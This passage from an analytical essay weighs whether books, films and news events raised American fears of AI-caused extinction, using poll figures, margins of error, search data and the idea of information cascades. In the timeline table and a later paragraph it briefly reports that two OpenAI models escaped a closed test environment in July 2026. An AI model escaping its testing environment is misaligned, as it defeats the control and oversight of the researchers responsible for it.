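With only 300 people in each survey, some of these changes could be due to chance. The usual margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 24% of 300 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300), or 4.8 points either way, and for 34% it is 5.4 points. The margin for the difference between the two surveys is √(4.8² + 5.4²), or about 7 points. The 10-point rise is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The rise from 12% to 15% is well within its margin and may not reflect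 a real change.

This calculation assumes a random sample, but the Observatory recruits from Prolific, a paid survey website. Prolific's users may hear more about AI than other people do, which would make 34% too high for the country as a whole. This matters less for the trend, provided the same sort of people have used Prolific throughout. The Observatory says that 34% is not very meaningful taken alone and that some participants don't answer seriously. Someone can also list AI third without thinking it likely, since the question asks for three causes even from people who expect humanity to survive.

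Polls by YouGov, a commercial polling company, also show growing fear of extinction, and they suggest the growth began before the most alarming book appeared. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024 YouGov found 36% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. A later YouGov poll, taken before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, found that concern had increased since March of that year. The book may have added to the rise later, but it can't have started it.

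Concern has also risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation for this than a popular work with a mostly liberal audience, though either could produce the pattern. President Trump has promoted AI enthusiastically, and people tend to distrust what the other side's president likes. Newpost reports a similar split in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 60% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for humanity.

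Polls can show a change in public concern only if they repeat a question with the same wording. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in mid-September 2026. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is about double YouGov's 36% from less than two years earlier, but it doesn't show that fear doubled, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that could "potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with.

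Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents doing harm by themselves. Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares all mainly warn about the second danger, which fewer people chose.

### Concern without priority

People can worry about AI without treating it as a top political issue. In early June 2026 The Argument, an American magazine, published a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, notes that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

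Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to what people considered important. These figures are rounded, but the gap would be small even if they were a percentage point off. Fiske noticed much the same pattern in attitudes to nuclear war in the 1980s.

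Some people who worry about AI may name other issues instead, though. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might name the cost of living, and one who fears losing a job to AI might name unemployment.

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. In April, 93% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected inflation and the cost of living to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 6% expected AI or data centres to be. Staff who believe that voters don't care about AI have little reason to urge their bosses to act on it quickly.

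Search data are another measure of public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked how often people searched for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" from the release of ChatGPT to the autumn of 2025. That period included an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement on extinction signed by leading scientists and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories about people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots pushed them up.

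*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the following month, so it can't have caused that increase. The data end too soon afterwards to show much about the book's effect. They also leave out searches for the book's title, for Yudkowsky or for phrases such as "will AI kill us". And someone who has just read a full article about extinction may not need to look it up. The low figures are good evidence that the warnings did not lead large numbers of people to search for more information, but weaker evidence that nobody absorbed them.

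### Which works could have affected which polls

A work can't affect a poll taken before it came out. Comparing release dates with poll dates therefore rules out some explanations for changes in public concern, but it can't confirm any.

| Date | Work or event | Earliest polls that could reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes out | Existential Risk Observatory, December 2025 |
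| February and March 2026 | Public opinion turns against new data centres | Jain, May and June 2026 |
| March 2026 | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas | Jain, May and June 2026; Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models escape a test environment, and AI company staff sign an open letter | Existential Risk Observatory, summer 2026 |
| Early September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
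| Mid-September 2026 | *The AI Doc* arrives on Netflix | Quinnipiac University, September 2026; Park, October 2026 |
| November 2026 | Outages disrupt email services and flights | Newpost, on the latest Reuters/Ipsos poll |

Pew's two June surveys provide the cleanest test of the book and the film's cinema run, because both works came out between the surveys and before the incidents of July. Concern rose from 50% to 52%, which could be chance, so neither work had a visible effect on how Americans felt about AI in daily life. But Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, and a reader could finish Yudkowsky and Soares's book terrified of superintelligence and still like using AI to sort their email.

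The Observatory's question is much closer to the book's subject, and its answers did change. The share naming AI rose by 9 points between April 2024 and December 2025, and by another 10 points in roughly the next eight months. The book came out near the end of the first period, but new AI models and news stories appeared throughout it. *The AI Doc* ran in cinemas during the second period, but the July incident also happened then, when two OpenAI models reportedly got out of the closed environment where researchers were testing them. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, then signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

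The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and what it calls "the rogue AI summer" caused the latest rise. It doesn't mention the film or the book. This is only one organisation's opinion, but the Observatory has no obvious reason to play down works that warn about the danger it exists to publicise.

Fear about jobs rose at a different time. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, before the summer's events and before many people could have seen *The AI Doc*. Citrini's memo about mass layoffs had come out in February, but most of its readers were probably investors. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Watching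 colleagues lose work to software, or reading about layoffs, can make people nervous even if they never see a documentary about AI.

After September, dates help little in separating the effects of individual works. Coxon's warning and the film's arrival on Netflix came within about a week of each other, so any later poll reflects both, as well as the July incident and months of argument about data centres. Answers to one Quinnipiac question suggest that all of this together had surprisingly little effect on general opinion. In its September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March.

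### How far one book can move a country

Simple arithmetic shows why a book's readers can hardly ever be visible in a national poll. Suppose 250,000 American adults read a book about AI risk, about as many people as bought *Superintelligence* worldwide. Suppose also that each of them raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 12 points, like the Harvard audience members who had known only a little about the subject. The United States has about 265 million adults, so the national average rises by

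250,000 × 12 ÷ 265,000,000 ≈ 0.01 points

The margin of error in Pew's June 2026 survey, 1.8 points, is about 160 times larger. The assumptions are also generous, because many buyers never finish a book, and people who buy one about AI risk have often made up their minds already.

The Observatory's figures lead to the same conclusion. If its sample represented the country, a 10-point rise would mean about 26 million more adults naming AI as a likely cause of extinction. That is over a hundred times the book's hypothetical readership.

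A film can move the national average more because more people see it. Around 100 million Americans, more than two-fifths of the population, watched *The Day After* in 1983. If each had shifted by 12 points, the national average would have moved by about 5 points, and pollsters would have noticed. Nobody has published a figure for how many people watched *The AI Doc*, but if 5 million American adults watched it and each shifted by 12 points, the average would rise by 0.2 points.

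So if a book has a large effect on public opinion, most of that effect must be on people who never read it but encounter its ideas through news coverage, officials or conversation. If stories about the book reached 100 million adults and moved each of them by one point, the national average would rise by nearly 0.4 points, more than thirty times the direct effect on readers. But ideas that spread this way are hard to trace to their source. A viewer who hears a senator warn about superintelligence can't tell whether the senator got the idea from Yudkowsky, from *The AI Doc* or from an aide who had been reading about the July incident, and the senator may not remember.

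### Why Jacob Coxon's warning spread

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post was viewed more than 100 million times within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million views in two days.

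These are views, not people, although Lichtenberg at one point treats them as 100 million accounts. One person can view a post several times, and many who saw this one live outside the United States. Even so, Coxon's warning reached far more people than Leike's or Sharma's, and Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had been saying much the same thing since 2023.

His main explanation is that the public was readier to listen. When Hinton resigned in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Polls and tracking by three organisations show that opinion on them shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having a data centre nearby. That made data centres less popular than nuclear power stations.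 In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

This is plausible, since people who already resent an industry will probably be quicker to share an insider's attack on it. But Sharma resigned in the month opinion began to turn, and his post didn't spread widely. The July incident and the staff letter came between the two resignations and may have mattered as much as electricity bills. Coxon also had unusual support from former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

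Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the *availability cascade*, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge a claim partly by how easily they can remember hearing it, so repeating a claim in public makes it seem more plausible to others, who then repeat it themselves. Eventually it may seem obvious to almost everyone, though no new evidence has appeared.

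A related idea, the *information cascade*, explains how even sensible people can be drawn in. Suppose two people separately consider Coxon's warning and endorse it. A third privately doubts it but reasons that two judgements probably outweigh one, and endorses it too. A fourth can see that the third would have endorsed it whatever they privately thought, so the fourth learns nothing from that endorsement and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of everyone after them, so the warning could collect a thousand endorsements that rest on two people's judgement.

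None of these steps depends on whether the warning is true, because people repeat claims that are familiar or that others have endorsed. A chance event, such as which well-known account shares a post first, may decide whether millions of people see it. Calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade therefore doesn't imply that he was wrong, and his 100 million views are not evidence that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton. Hubinger's support is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost, because he knew the company's work and could judge the claim himself.

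Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg warns that a cascade can make agreement look far wider than it is. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of that month fits this warning fairly well, because people's expectations of AI in their own lives had barely changed since the spring.
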